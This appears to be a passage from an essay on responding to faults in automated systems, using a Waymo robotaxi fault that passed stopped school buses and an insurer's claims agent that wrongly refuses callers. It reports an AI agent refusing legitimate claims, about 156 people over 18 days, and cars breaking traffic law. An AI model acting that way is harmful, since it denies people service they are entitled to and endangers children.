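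A deadline helps only if there is a penalty for missing it. The district's tickets were small. Bot Mutiny reports that they were $300 each, so 24 would come to $7,200. The penalties for failing to answer NHTSA's questions could reach $139 million. But those penalties, like most of the legal deadlines for reporting incidents, applied only to answering the regulator, and a company can answer on time while the failures continue. An insurer's urgent line should therefore have one time limit for protecting the caller and another for checking that the fault is gone.

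### Reasons for caution

Organisations sometimes hesitate for reasons other than self-protection. Human drivers in Austin still pass stopped school buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year. In the incident on 12 January, Waymo's car was one of six vehicles that illegally passed the bus. If robotaxis stopped running for eight hours of every school day, some of their passengers would travel with human drivers instead, and children might be no safer.

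Settling this would require knowing how often robotaxis and human drivers each pass the stopped buses they meet. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars had encountered, which would give half of the comparison. Even if robotaxis passed them less often, a software fault can repeat in thousands of cars until someone repairs it, unlike the single mistake that gets a human driver a ticket.

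A hasty repair can also do damage. The school bus fault was a side effect of a software update, and a careless fix could have left cars blocking the vehicles they were designed to make way for. Waymo tested its fix and released it gradually, reaching the last car 18 days after the decision. That seems a reasonable pace for software that drives 3,067 cars.

The need to test a repair is a less convincing reason to change nothing in the meantime. A company that needs 18 days for testing can usually find a temporary limit that is less disruptive than a full shutdown, such as keeping empty cars off bus routes at boarding times. The claims agent would wrongly refuse another 156 people in those 18 days, about 13 of which are working days. Holding back only the refusals that match the fault would prevent this.
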